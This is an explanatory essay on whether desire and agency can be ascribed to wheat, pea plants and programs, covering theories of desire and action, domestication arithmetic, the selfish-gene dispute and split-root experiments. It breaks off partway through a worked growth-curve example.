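# Whether "want" and "agency" apply to crops, machines and software

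## What is being asked, and what "want" and "agent" mean

People often describe plants, machines and programs in words they first learned to use about each other. A farming handbook contains the advice that wheat wants to be sown before the frosts. A heating engineer explains that a bedroom is cold because the thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees but hangs above a radiator. A chess commentator says that the program wants to win and will not settle for a draw. Most listeners understand these sentences easily, but philosophers, biologists and computer scientists disagree about whether they are true. They disagree in much the same way about whether wheat, thermostats and programs are agents, meaning things that act rather than merely have effects.

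### Meaning, reference and truth

Some of the disagreement comes from treating three separate questions as one. We can ask whether the sentence "the thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees" is meaningful (whether a competent speaker can understand it), what its words refer to, and whether it is true.

People can understand a word that refers to nothing, or use one word for two different things without knowing it. In the nineteenth century, astronomers searched for a planet called Vulcan inside the orbit of Mercury. They understood one another's sentences about Vulcan, although no such planet existed. Jewellers used the word "jade" for centuries for two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, without knowing that there were two. If "want" is like "jade", the state it names in a person and the state it names in a pea plant may have little in common.

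The subject of the sentence can also be ambiguous. "Wheat" can mean a grain, a plant, a field or a species, and "the program" can mean the code in a file or one copy running on one machine. A claim about what a species wants might be false of every plant in it. We can check whether a thing has a state only when it is clear which thing and which state are meant.

Even before that, some answers are better than others. If the dial is set to 20, the engineer will correct a colleague who says the thermostat wants the room at 25. This shows that people who talk this way are tracking something about the device. It doesn't show that either claim is literally true, since metaphors can also fit or fail to fit.

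Writers on the subject sometimes call crops and software "non-agents" and then ask whether they can want anything. The label presupposes, before anyone has examined a plant or a program, that it is false to call them agents. If only agents can want things, the label also implies that crops and software want nothing.

### Lacks, urges and considered preferences

The verb "want" came into English from Old Norse with the meaning "to lack", and that sense survives in "for want of a nail" and "the roses want pruning". A gardener who says the roses want pruning means that they lack something that would do some good, not that they have a state of mind. The same is true of someone who says a fence wants painting. The pruning may serve the gardener rather than the rose, since a dog rose in a hedge flowers for years without it. In this sense, "wheat wants to be sown before the frosts" can be sound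 farming advice without implying that wheat has a mind.

The other senses are psychological. A woman trying to give up smoking can want a cigarette and at the same time want, on reflection, not to smoke. The first want is an urge and the second a considered preference, and she can have both without contradicting herself. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt based his account of persons on such cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, he argued in 1971 that persons differ from other agents in having desires about their own desires. On that view, a creature could have urges but no considered preferences.

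The philosopher of biology Kim Sterelny has argued that animal behaviour explained by desires can sometimes be explained equally well by drives. Philosophers usually think of a desire as representing the thing desired, whereas a drive can be a more basic mechanism that pushes the animal to act without representing anything. So a biologist may accept that an animal is under some internal pressure to feed and still doubt that it wants food.

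### Theories of desire

Philosophers mostly write "desire" where other people say "want", and the two words are interchangeable except where "want" means lack. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Nora, who wants tea. Typically she will make herself some, she will find the thought of tea pleasant and its absence unpleasant, her mind will keep returning to it, and tea will seem to her a good idea. The main theories differ over which of these is the wanting and which merely tend to accompany it. The question hardly matters in practice for people, who mostly show these signs together, but it matters a great deal for things that show only one.

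According to the dispositional theory, which has the most adherents, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Nora wants tea if she is disposed to go to the kettle, or to the café if she believes the kettle is broken. She can want tea without going, for example if she is asleep or would rather finish a letter. The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe stated the basic idea: "The primitive sign of wanting is trying to get." Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, points out that an account of this kind characterises desire by its role in combination with belief, not by any feeling.

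Without the mention of belief, anything disposed to bring about a result would desire that result, and a woman with a stutter would count as wanting to stutter. With it, anyone who claims that a thermostat wants warmth has to explain what the thermostat believes. According to the philosopher Dennis Stampe, even the fuller version counts too many things as desires. A nervous tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make him double-fault may become disposed to serve that way because of that belief, even though he does not want to double-fault. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau revise the theory to say that a desire is a state whose biological function is to produce the action, whether or not it succeeds. The opposite objection is that the theory excludes desires that no action could serve, such as a wish never to have been born. Defenders of the theory tend to reply that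 these are wishes and not desires proper.

On pleasure-based theories, Nora wants tea if she is disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to her that she is having tea, and displeasure when it seems to her that she is not. Galen Strawson, who defends such a view, imagines creatures that have never been able to act but can be pleased or displeased by what happens around them. They seem to want the things that would please them, although the dispositional theory implies that they want nothing. The usual objection to pleasure-based theories is that pleasure seems to be an effect of getting what one wants. If so, it cannot be the wanting itself, since a cause is distinct from its effect.

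A third family of theories ties desire to the good. In the oldest version, which may go back to Socrates, Nora wants tea if she believes that tea is good. David Lewis showed that a precise form of this idea leads to inconsistencies within standard decision theory, because rational people revise their beliefs and their motivations by different rules. Stampe and Graham Oddie therefore replace belief with appearance: Nora wants tea if tea looks good to her, just as a stranger may look to her like Mikhail Gorbachev even if she believes he is someone else. This fits the ordinary experience of believing that something would be good but feeling no desire for it. Rats are a problem for both versions, because they seem to want to get away from cats but do not seem to represent anything as good.

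The philosopher Timothy Schroeder starts from neuroscience. On his learning-based theory, Nora wants tea if she uses representations of having tea to drive reward-based learning, the largely unconscious process by which rewards shape later behaviour. In people, the dopamine-releasing reward system carries out this learning. Its activity normally leads to action and pleasure too, which is why people associate all three with wanting, but Schroeder thinks only the learning is essential. Carolyn Morillo looked at the same system and concluded that its activity is itself pleasure, but rats deprived of the system can still enjoy tastes, which counts against her view. Schroeder's theory implies that a creature could want sunny days even if it could neither move nor feel anything about the weather, which many critics find outlandish. He replies that desire is a natural kind, so investigation may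 show that it differs from what everyday thinking suggests. His survey article *Desire* (2006) names action, pleasure and reward-based learning as the three main candidates among naturalistic theories.

T. M. Scanlon describes a sense of desire that consists in directed attention: the thought of tea keeps occurring to Nora in a favourable light, and her attention keeps being drawn to considerations in favour of it. Holistic theorists say that Nora wants tea if she shows enough of the features associated with wanting, without choosing one as the defining feature. Functionalists look for these features in the causes and effects of her inner states, while interpretivists look for them in behaviour that an interpreter can legitimately make sense of as wanting. Holistic theorists usually leave vague how much is enough, so their theories may not settle whether a thing with half of these features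 wants anything.

All these theorists face the question of what exactly is desired. "Nora wants tea" doesn't specify whether she would be satisfied just to have a cup or would need to drink it, or whether next year would do. There is normally a fact about what would satisfy her, and the encyclopedia's entry makes the same point about an owl that wants a vole. It is fair to ask for a similar fact when someone says that wheat or a program wants something.

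### Senses of "agent"

A chemist calls bleach an oxidising agent because of what it does to other substances. In this broad sense, anything that causes a change in something else is an agent. Biologists and computer scientists more often mean a goal-directed system, one that tends to reach the same end from different starting points and by different means. Philosophers of action usually mean someone who acts for reasons. In law and commerce, an agent represents another person, as when an estate agent sells a house for its owner. In ethics, the word commonly means a person whom others can hold responsible for what she does. An estate agent fits all of these descriptions, while bleach fits only the first. A four-year-old who hides a biscuit from her brother acts for a reason, but a court would not hold her responsible for it.

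In *What's at Stake in Debates about Plant Agency?*, Sandford, a philosopher at Kingston University London, doubts that simply fixing a definition of "agent" would help. She argues that the word draws its meaning in each discipline partly from its uses in the others. A philosopher of biology can stipulate a sense for plants, but readers will still associate it with human agents and raise the same complaints. She thinks these associations are productive for plant science because they prompt new questions. Her argument explains well why the dispute over plants keeps returning, but it gives less reason to think that a stipulated definition must mislead a writer who states it and sticks to it.

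### Theories of agency

Frankfurt described the problem of action as explaining the contrast between what an agent does and what merely happens to him. If Nora switches on the kettle and later sneezes, both are movements of her body, and in a loose sense she did both. The problem is to explain what makes switching on the kettle an action when the sneeze merely happened to her.

Donald Davidson's answer became the standard theory. Nora wants tea and believes that boiling water is the way to get it. This desire and belief cause her hand to move, and they are also her reason for moving it. If the click of the switch wakes her flatmate, Nora has also woken the flatmate, though not intentionally, because moving her hand and waking the flatmate are the same event under different descriptions. The mental states must also cause the movement in the right way. In Davidson's own example, a climber intends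 to loosen his grip to get rid of a man on his rope, and the intention unnerves him so much that his hand opens. The right states have caused the right movement, but he has performed no action. Such cases, called deviant causal chains, have been the most persistent difficulty for the theory.

Under the standard theory, what counts as an agent depends on what can have beliefs and desires. Davidson thought that only creatures with language could have them. Others ascribe them to an animal whenever doing so best explains its behaviour. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) similarly defines intentional agency as the capacity to pursue goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires, and he does not restrict it to living things. Most proponents of the standard theory require an agent to have the right internal states with the right content. Daniel Dennett judges ascriptions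 of belief and desire by the predictions they yield, so his intentional stance leaves no obvious obstacle to artificial agents.

Frankfurt disagreed with the standard theory about what makes a movement an action. He thought it was the agent's guidance of the movement while it is going on. As Nora carries a full cup across the room, she keeps correcting its tilt, and her reasons for wanting tea do not explain how she keeps it steady. Frankfurt supported his view with the example of a spider walking across a table. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the spider directly controls the movements of its legs, and those movements have a purpose for the spider. If someone pulled its legs along with threads instead, the spider would be passive.

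The lecture notes *Frankfurt's Argument from Spiders* lay out the following argument. The lives of spiders contain the same contrast between actions and mere happenings as the lives of people. Spiders have no intentions and do not deliberate, so intention cannot explain the contrast in spiders. Since the contrast is the same in people, intention cannot explain it there either.

The conclusion follows, so a defender of Davidson has to reject a premise. One option is to deny that spiders lack intentions, and *Mind and Reality Lecture 12* refers students to research on spider cognition for that question. The other is to deny that the contrast is the same, to treat the standard theory as an account of one central kind of agency, and to accept that there are simpler kinds. A defender who takes the second option gives up little, but concedes the point that matters most for plants and machines,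 which is that something can act without having intentions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency*, several defenders of the standard theory have argued that they can explain guidance after all.

Tyler Burge (2009), in *Primitive agency and natural norms*, extends the thought to simpler forms of life and to action that requires no reasoning. For him, the important thing is that the behaviour comes from the whole organism and not just from one of its parts. Nora's reaching for the cup is hers in this way, while the digestion of her tea only happens in her.

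The most detailed account of minimal agency is *Defining Agency*, by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, three researchers in cognitive science and robotics. They object that rival definitions rely on terms that themselves need explaining. For example, a well-known textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig counts as an agent anything that can be viewed as perceiving its surroundings through sensors and acting on them through effectors, which leaves perceiving and acting unexplained. *Defining Agency* proposes its own conditions, each necessary and together sufficient.

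The first is individuality, which means that the system must set itself apart from its surroundings by its own workings. A living cell does this by constantly rebuilding the membrane around it. The pen, lamp and computer on a desk do not, since they form a "workplace" only because someone groups them together.

The second is interactional asymmetry: the system must be the source of its activity. Energy spent is a poor measure of this, since a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work. Barandiaran and colleagues write the condition as follows, with S for the state of the system and E for the state of its environment:

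$$\frac{dS}{dt}=F_Q(S,E),\qquad \frac{dE}{dt}=G_Q(S,E),\qquad \Delta p=H_T(S)$$

The first two equations are symmetrical because the system and the environment each change in a way that depends on both, under a set of conditions Q. The third breaks the symmetry because, for some stretch of time T, the system itself alters p, which is part of those conditions. A person who dives off a cliff descends in much the same way as one who falls, but in the instant before, the diver's muscles change her situation from standing on rock to falling freely.

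The third condition is normativity, which means that something must count as success or failure for the system itself. Unlike a planet, which cannot fail to follow the laws of nature, a bacterium can fail to find food, and then it stops existing. The norm arises because the organism falls apart unless it keeps doing certain things.

A few cases show how the three conditions apply. A gas in a container is not even an individual, because the container sets its limits. A cell undergoing passive osmosis is an individual and may benefit from the process, but it does not drive the process. The same is true of a kitten being warmed by its mother. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease originate in that person but do not follow any norm of hers. A bacterium that swims towards food meets all three conditions, so it is an agent. Nora is an agent for the same reasons when she lifts her cup.

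Whether machines can be agents is less clear. Barandiaran and colleagues hold that life is sufficient but not necessary for agency. A self-sustaining web of habits or neural activity might serve in place of a metabolism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on agency treats metabolic self-maintenance as part of their account and infers that artificial systems lack even minimal agency, which is stricter than what they wrote. Barandiaran and colleagues do exclude systems that only satisfy norms imposed from outside, such as those that optimise an externally fixed function. That seems to exclude a program that maximises a score its designers chose.

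Fermín Fulda, a philosopher at Western University in Canada, understands agency as a capacity to respond to affordances, the opportunities for action that a creature's surroundings offer it. He thinks the question of whether a bacterium has a mind rests on the mistaken assumption that agency requires cognition. Anyone who assumes this has to treat bacteria either as mere automata or as full-blown thinkers. But their behaviour is too adaptive for automata, and it lacks the open-ended responsiveness to reasons that thinkers have.

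Showing that something is an agent therefore does not automatically show that it wants anything. Someone who accepts Barandiaran's conditions and the dispositional theory of desire can hold that a bacterium acts but wants nothing, because it has no beliefs. It is also possible, following Strawson, to hold that a creature wants a great deal but cannot act.

### The possible verdicts

There are at least six possible verdicts on a sentence such as "the thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees". The philosopher Carrie Figdor gives a related list of four readings for the language of biology.

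- It may be literally true, because "wants" refers to the same kind of state in the thermostat as in Nora, and the thermostat is in that state.
- It may be a metaphor, false if taken at its word and useful all the same, as "the sun rises" is.
- It may be true in a separate technical sense, like the purposes that Desmond and Huneman describe as "purposive in name only", which many biologists explain entirely by natural selection.
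- It may be nonsense, a grammatical string of words that describes no possible state of affairs and so is not even false.
- It may be indeterminate, because nothing in the way people have used "want" so far settles whether it covers thermostats.
- Or the choice may be one of words alone, with both sides agreed on every fact about the thermostat and divided only over what to call those facts, a suspicion for which David Chalmers has devised a test.

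## Wheat: natural selection described as wanting

### The claim that wheat domesticated people

In the farming handbook's advice that wheat wants to be sown before the frosts, "want" need only have its older sense of "lack". Some popular writers on the history of farming make the stronger claim that wheat got people to sow it. The best-known version comes from the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari, in *Sapiens* (2011). He asks readers to consider the beginning of farming from the viewpoint of wheat. Ten thousand years ago it was a wild grass with a small range in the Middle East, and it now covers about 870,000 square miles, almost ten times the area of Britain. Harari explains this spread by saying that wheat manipulated human beings to its advantage. People cleared stones and weeds for it and carried water to it, and in his view most of them worked harder and ate worse than foragers.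 He concludes that wheat, rice and potatoes domesticated people, rather than the reverse.

Archaeologists can check Harari's claims that wheat spread and that early farmers suffered hardship. He also says he measures wheat's success by survival and reproduction. But he doesn't explain what he means by "manipulation", and he gives little sign that the word is a figure of speech, apart from inviting readers to take wheat's viewpoint.

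The American journalist Michael Pollan is more careful in *The Botany of Desire* (2001), a book about apples, tulips, cannabis and potatoes. Dr Pat Reads' *The Botany of Desire by Michael Pollan* (2015) quotes his claim that it makes "just as much sense" to regard domestication as something plants have done to us. But Farnam Street's *Coevolution and Artificial Selection* reproduces a passage in which he writes that a plant made him grow it only in the sense that a flower "makes" a bee visit (the quotation marks are his). He adds that evolution needs no will or intention, and that its products look clever only in retrospect.

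Pollan's essay about planting potatoes, *The Way We Live Now*, is worded more loosely. He asks whether he chose the potatoes or they made him plant them, and answers "Both." He writes that plants "care about" making copies of themselves and have "discovered" how to play on animals' desires, and he describes wheat fields as something the grasses have done to us. His literal claim is that people select potatoes by their preferences just as bees select flowers by theirs, and that it makes no difference to the potato that people are sometimes aware of what they prefer. The Ottoman Turks, for example, liked tulips with long, pointed petals. Such petals gave a tulip no advantage in the wild but more offspring in Ottoman gardens.

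Long before either writer, the archaeologist David Rindos gave a technical account of the same relationship in *The Origins of Agriculture* (1984). Harari describes a plant as if it had plans, whereas Rindos tried to explain farming without relying on anyone's plans, including the farmers'. According to Danny Yee's 1994 review, Rindos began by attacking what he called the "paradigm of consciousness", the assumption that agriculture must have started with a deliberate change in what people did.

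Rindos describes three kinds of domestication. At first people eat wild plants and scatter the seeds, as other animals do, unintentionally altering the plants. Later they burn off vegetation, store seed and plant it, until the people and the plants depend on each other. In the last kind, people control nearly the whole life of the crop, from tillage to the choice of seed. His mathematical model tracks domesticated plants as a share of all available food plants. It requires neither a deliberate change in behaviour nor population pressure, and it predicts that domestication is much older than agriculture. An earlier article, *Symbiosis, Instability, and the Origins and Spread of Agriculture* (1980), attributes domestication to coevolved mutualism, in which two species evolve in ways that benefit each other, so that neither wheat nor people did the domesticating alone.

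Evidence from insects partly supports Rindos. *The Convergent Evolution of Agriculture in Humans and Insects* (Schultz, Gawne and Peregrine, eds., 2021) lists at least 14 separate origins of agriculture among people and at least 15 among insects, such as the ants and termites that grow fungus for food. The first ants to farm presumably had no plan, so farming can begin without one, although this doesn't show that human farmers had none.

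Schultz and colleagues define domestication as a farmer species modifying another species genetically in ways that benefit the farmer but would make the other less fit in its original surroundings. For wheat to have domesticated people in this sense, as Harari says it did, it must have altered them genetically in ways that helped wheat and left them worse at foraging. Harari points out that "domesticate" comes from the Latin for "house" and that people are the ones who live in houses, but this is wordplay. His evidence is mostly about labour, diet and population, and it supports the more modest conclusion that people and wheat came to depend on each other and that many people were worse off as a result.

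### Selection in a field of wheat

When an ear of wild wheat ripens, it shatters, or breaks apart, and drops its grain on the ground, where it can sprout. A few plants have a mutation that keeps the ear whole, which is a handicap in the wild because the grain stays on the stalk. But if people cut the ears, carry them home and sow part of the harvest the next year, grain that stays on the stalk is more likely to end up in the next crop.

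An invented example shows how quickly this could work. Suppose that 5% of the ears in a field keep their grain and 95% shatter, that every ear bears the same amount of grain, and that plants resemble their parents. The farmer resows 90% of the grain from the ears that keep it, but only 40% from the shattering ears, because the rest has fallen and is lost. In a field of 1,000 ears, the 50 that keep their grain contribute as much seed as 45 full ears, and the other 950 as much as 380. The grain-keeping kind therefore makes up 45/425, or 10.6%, of the next crop.

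The same step repeats every season. If *p* is the share of ears that keep their grain in season *t*, the odds *p*/(1 − *p*) grow by a constant factor:

$$\frac{p_{t+1}}{1-p_{t+1}}=\frac{0.90}{0.40}\times\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}=2.25\times\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

The share is 21.0% after two seasons, 37.5% after three, 57.4% after four and above 99% after ten. Only the ratio of the two percentages matters, so the result would be the same if the household ate nine tenths of both kinds of grain and resowed 9% and 4%.

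Crops in real fields changed far more slowly. In 1990 the archaeobotanist Gordon Hillman and the biologist Stuart Davies estimated, from experiments with wild wheat and barley, that the change could take less than two centuries with favourable harvesting and sowing methods. Ancient plant remains have since pointed to a longer process. The archaeologists Dorian Fuller and Tim Denham, in their chapter of the 2021 volume, report that domestication traits took between 2,000 and 4,000 years to evolve. For several kinds of wheat in Southwest Asia, they date the process to between about 9500 and 7000 BC.

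The equation shows roughly how weak selection must have been. To go from 5% to 95% of a field, the odds have to multiply by 361. Over 2,500 annual harvests, that requires a factor of only about 1.0024 a season, compared with the 2.25 assumed in the example. Several things could have made the advantage this small. If people gathered ears before they were fully ripe, they lost little grain from the shattering kind. If fallen grain sprouted where it lay, it joined the next crop anyway. If a household topped up its seed from wild stands, it undid part of the previous year's change. The factor of 1.0024 is an average, so selection may have been strong in some places and absent in others.

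According to Fuller and Denham, most specialists in early agriculture think that people brought about these changes unintentionally, a process Darwin called "unconscious selection". A minority think domestication was more like a discovery, made by people who had formed the idea of a domesticated plant as distinct from a wild one. Robert Spengler, whose book *Nature's Greatest Success* is discussed in an episode of Eat This Podcast, takes the majority view further and describes crop traits as an evolutionary response to surroundings that people had altered without forethought.

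### What "wants" adds to the arithmetic

The calculation uses only a starting share, two percentages and the assumption that plants resemble their parents. Someone who knows these can predict the next crop, and adding that the wheat wants to be sown does not change the prediction.

The phrase can still help a biologist quickly form hypotheses about which traits should spread. If wheat did want farmers to sow it, one might expect it to hold on to its grain, ripen all at once and sprout as soon as it was in wet soil. Domesticated cereals tend to differ from their wild relatives in these ways. They also have larger seeds, which give seedlings a better start in cleared ground. But the phrase does nothing to confirm the hypotheses, and a biologist who asked directly which traits would raise a plant's share of the next sowing would reach the same list.

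Describing selection as wanting can also mislead. It is unclear what is supposed to have the want. In the example, the species gets sown whichever kind of ear prevails, and the individual ears do not change; only the proportion of one kind to the other does. The supposed want would also have to reverse when people began to harvest, since until then the successful plants were the ones that scattered their own grain. Yet this reversal need not have involved a change inside any plant.

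Saying that wheat "wants" something might also suggest foresight, which natural selection lacks. Tough ears spread because they did well in the last harvest, even though they leave the crop dependent on farmers who may one day abandon the field. Pollan describes a similar outcome in orchards. Growers propagate apples by grafting, so the trees stay genetically identical while their pests keep evolving, and eventually the trees need chemical protection to survive.

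Weeds also make it hard to read the idiom as describing a bargain. Rye and some kinds of oats began as weeds in other crops, and farmers tried to get rid of them. The survivors were often those that most resembled the crop or grew best in the same ploughed soil, and some became so successful that people started to grow them for food. Anyone who says that wheat wanted farmers to sow it would have to say the same of rye, even when farmers were pulling it up.

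None of the theories of desire in the previous section implies that wheat, as a species, wants anything. It has no beliefs to combine with a disposition to act, it presumably feels no pleasure at being sown, and it does not learn from rewards. Millikan and Papineau's appeal to biological function comes closest, since a tough ear may well have the function of getting grain into the harvest. But their theory is about states that produce actions, and a tough ear, like an eggshell, is only a structure with a function. Experiments on pea plants address the separate question of whether a single plant does anything more like wanting within its own lifetime.

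We could still make the sentence true by defining "wheat wants P" to mean that certain traits have spread in wheat because they brought about P. In that sense, wheat has wanted farmers to sow it ever since harvesting began to favour tough ears. The drawbacks of this kind of definition were the subject of a bitter dispute about genes.

### The quarrel over selfish genes

In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), the biologist Richard Dawkins argued that natural selection is best understood as a process in which genes compete to leave copies of themselves. He described organisms, including people, as "survival machines" for their genes. The philosopher Mary Midgley attacked the book in *Gene-juggling* (1979), beginning with the objection that "Genes cannot be selfish or unselfish, any more than atoms can be jealous". She argued that a unit of self-interest has to be a self, and that there are no selves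 in DNA.

Midgley accepted metaphor in science, and thought that a scientific model is a metaphor with some of its implications carefully removed. Biologists who write about a "mechanism" in a cell, for instance, have given up the implication that someone designed it, and they may not bring that implication back to enliven their writing. She accused Dawkins of admitting that genes have no conscious aims and then relying on the everyday sense of "selfish" to make his theory seem to bear on human motives. She thought that without this everyday sense he was left with a claim about the unit of selection, and that the claim was false because genes work together in complicated ways and seldom control a piece of behaviour on their own.

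Dawkins (1981), in *In Defence of Selfish Genes*, replied that Midgley had ignored his definition. Biologists call an entity altruistic if its behaviour increases another's chances of survival and reduces its own, and selfish if it does the opposite. The definition refers only to effects, so it can apply to an oak tree without implying that the oak has feelings. An oak would count as altruistic if it grew fewer leaves than was best for it and so shaded nearby saplings less, and natural selection might favour this if the saplings were its relatives. Dawkins asked why Midgley had not also told physicists, who use "charm" to name a property of quarks, that particles cannot have charm.

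He also restated the idiom in literal terms. Genes that make mothers care for their young become common over time because the infants who carry them tend to receive care and survive, while infants who carry genes for neglect tend to die. Neither the genes nor the mothers have to calculate anything, just as someone can catch a ball without solving the equations for its path.

In *Selfish Genes and Social Darwinism*, Midgley (1983) apologised for her tone but kept her objections. She argued that writers may give an ordinary word a restricted sense, but that this sense should lie within the word's normal meaning. "Selfish" normally refers to motive, which Dawkins's definition leaves out. She asked why he had not written "self-replicating" or "competitive" instead. She considered the physicists' term "charm" harmless because no reader could take a sentence about quarks in the everyday sense.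 Many sentences about selfish genes can be read that way, and readers may come to believe that people are fundamentally selfish.

Dawkins was right that a clear definition can make an odd-sounding sentence true, and nothing he said implied that genes have feelings. *Misunderstanding Richard Dawkins*, a later defence, dismisses the idea that he believed this as too bizarre to take seriously. He had also said plainly that he disapproved of egoism as an ethic and doubted it as a psychological theory. Midgley's genetic objection also has limited force, at least for a case like wheat, where changes in one or two genes can stop an ear from shattering, because a gene can depend on many others for its effects and still spread through the difference it makes.

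But Dawkins defended his language in two inconsistent ways. In the book he called talk of genes with aims a licence, acceptable because he could always translate it into respectable terms. In the reply he wrote that biologists do not mean "selfish" even metaphorically. The first defence treats the language as metaphor and the second treats it as technical. Midgley's best evidence is a sentence from the book in which a gene for sexual reproduction "manipulates" other genes "for its own selfish ends". Dawkins's definition covers "selfish" but not "manipulates" or "ends". Strictly translated, the sentence means only that a gene affects other genes and becomes more common as a result.

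Under the same test, Harari's sentence "Wheat manipulated people to its advantage" becomes "some traits of wheat affected what people did, and wheat became more common as a result". The second version is very likely true, but much less surprising. Harari, unlike Dawkins, offers no definition of his own to support his wording.

### Organisms as agents and selection as an agent

The philosopher of biology Samir Okasha examined the idiom more systematically in *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018). He distinguishes two practices that biologists often mix. One is to treat an evolved organism as an agent and its traits as means to a goal, such as survival or reproduction. A botanist does this when she says that a plant closes its pores in dry weather to save water. The other is to treat natural selection itself as the agent, as when writers say that Mother Nature chose the tougher ears.

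Okasha thinks it can be legitimate to treat an organism as an agent, provided it has what he calls unity of purpose, meaning that its traits evolved because they contribute to the same overall goal. Most organisms come close to meeting this condition because nearly all of their genes reach the next generation by the same route. A wheat plant's genes, for example, generally get into the next crop only if the plant sets seed.

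The condition fails in some house mice, which carry a stretch of chromosome, the *t* haplotype, that impairs sperm lacking it. A male with one copy can pass it to 90% or more of his offspring, whereas an ordinary gene would reach half of them. Mice with two copies often die before birth, or are sterile if male. Nobody can explain both this stretch of chromosome and the rest of the mouse as means to one goal. Describing a gene as having interests of its own is most useful in such cases, because one part of the animal has evolved at the expense of the others.

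By this standard a single wheat plant may qualify as an agent, but wheat as a species does not. The plants in a field compete for light. A tall plant shades its neighbours and may leave more seed than they do, even though a field of tall plants puts resources into straw that could have gone into grain. The species has no goal to which both the tall plant and its shaded neighbours contribute. Harari needs "wheat wants to be sown" to mean that wheat as a whole pursued its advantage across several continents, and on that reading the sentence fails Okasha's condition.

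Okasha is much more doubtful about treating selection as an agent. An agent is supposed to choose the option that best serves its goal, but selection can make a population worse off, as it does when tall plants spread. Midgley made a related point in 1979, writing that the word "select" encourages people to look for a single purpose, as though evolution were an employer hiring workers to maximise profits. In her view, an organism that leaves descendants has mostly just avoided many disasters and was not selected to achieve any one thing.

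Wheat is an unusual case because agents have done some of the selecting. In the twentieth century, plant breeders deliberately chose short-stemmed wheats, partly because these put more of their growth into grain. The breeders literally selected these wheats and had a goal in doing so. The people who first harvested wild wheat also had goals, such as eating through the winter, but the majority view is that a tougher ear was not one of them.

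### Agency as making a difference

Many geographers and archaeologists say wheat has agency without meaning it has goals. Their usage owes much to the French sociologist Bruno Latour. In *Reassembling the Social* (2005), he defines an actor as anything that modifies a state of affairs by making a difference. His test is whether the thing changes the course of someone else's action. Hitting a nail with a hammer is different from hitting it without one, so the hammer is a participant in the action.

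Prairie Public's *The Agency of Wheat*, an essay by the American historian Tom Isern, defines agency as the ability to influence the course of history. Wheat easily meets that definition. Isern mentions the gluten that lets wheat flour make a porous loaf, and the genetic variability that gave farmers and breeders so much to select from. If wheat had lacked either, people would have farmed and eaten differently. *Ingrained* (2012), by the geographers Lesley Head, Jennifer Atchison and Alison Gates, makes a more extended case, based partly on interviews with Australian farmers and others who handle the crop. It treats domestication as a joint and continuing process, in which plants have affected people at least as much as the reverse.

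One objection is that this erases the distinction between acting and merely having effects, since droughts, volcanoes and bleach also change what people do. The Swedish human ecologist Andreas Malm argues along these lines in *The Progress of This Storm* (2018). He would reserve "agency" for beings that act intentionally, partly because attributing agency to everything makes it harder to identify the people who chose to burn coal. Another objection is that biologists already have the concept of coevolution, which describes how two species affect each other without suggesting that either acts.

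Latour anticipated part of this. He denied that hammers and baskets cause or intend what people do with them, but said that things can still allow, encourage, suggest or block an action. As a rule of method, he held that researchers should not decide before looking that only the humans in a situation matter. Head and her co-authors similarly reply that they do not want to abolish differences between people and plants, but want researchers to establish them from evidence without assuming that they form a ranking.

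This is a reasonable defence of the research. A historian who traces gluten's role in events may notice things that a historian of kings and parliaments would miss. But the defence meets the objection by using "agency" in a sense that doesn't conflict with Frankfurt's and Davidson's accounts of action. A geographer who says that wheat has agency and a philosopher who says that wheat never acts can both be right, provided that neither draws conclusions from the other's sense of the word. Isern comes close to doing so when he writes that wheat has "an independent sort of intelligence". His evidence is that wheat varies genetically and makes good bread, which explains its influence on history but doesn't suggest that it is intelligent.

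## Pea plants: experiments on choice and four readings of "prefer"

### Roots divided between two pots

A pea plant can grow more root on one side than the other and shift the balance later if the soil changes, whereas an ear of wheat either shatters or keeps its grain, and the plant cannot switch. To study the pea's flexibility, botanists cut the tip off a seedling's main root so that two equal roots grow in its place, then plant each root in its own pot. Some weeks later they weigh the roots to see how the plant has divided its growth.

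In *Pea Plants Show Risk Sensitivity* (2016), Dener, Kacelnik and Shemesh split the roots of pea plants between two pots to test how the plants respond to uncertainty. In a preliminary experiment, the plants grew more root in the pot with more nutrients, much as animals forage harder where food is plentiful. The researchers then gave both pots the same average nutrient concentration, but kept the concentration constant in one and varied it in the other. According to Oxford University's *Not so pea-brained after all! Pea plants demonstrate ability to ‘gamble’* (2016), the plants grew more root in the variable pot when the average was below 0.01 grams per litre, and more in the constant pot when it was 0.15 grams per litre or higher.

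The researchers had predicted this reversal from risk-sensitivity theory, which biologists use to explain why animals sometimes gamble and sometimes play safe. They illustrate it with a traveller who is stranded without money. She can take $800 for certain, or toss a coin for $1,000 or nothing. The toss is worth $500 on average, so most people would take the $800. But if the fare home is $900, the $800 leaves her stranded, while the toss gives her an even chance of getting home. If the fare were $700, the toss would be a needless risk. Her aim is the same in both cases, but she should gamble only when the safe option doesn't cover what she needs.

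A pea in very poor soil is in a similar position. The constant pot is certain to give it too few nutrients, while the variable pot may supply enough for a few weeks. In richer soil the constant pot supplies enough, so the plant has little to gain from the variable one. Shemesh told Newsweek that "if you're on edge of survival, you might as well take risks".

The comparison with the traveller is inexact because she gets only one toss, while a pot whose nutrients rise and fall many times will eventually come close to its average. Gambling on that pot therefore helps only if the plant's need is urgent. Another laboratory might well find the reversal at different concentrations, because split-root methods vary widely. *Ensuring robustness in scientific research, split-root assays as an example case* describes differences even among experiments on one species (the small weed *Arabidopsis*) and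 one nutrient, including how long the plants grow, how much light they get and which concentrations count as high and low.

### A growth curve with the same effect

Dener and colleagues point out that the plants may not have evolved to deal with variability. Roots respond non-linearly to nitrogen (doubling the nitrogen does not double the growth), and this alone might produce some of the pattern.

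An invented example shows how. Suppose that a root's weekly growth *g*, in millimetres, depends only on the nutrient level *n* around it that week, in arbitrary units:

$$g(n)=\frac{100\,n^2}{n^2+16}$$

At low nutrient levels the curve is convex, so each extra unit adds more growth than the one before. Above a level of about 2.3 it is concave, and each extra unit adds less.

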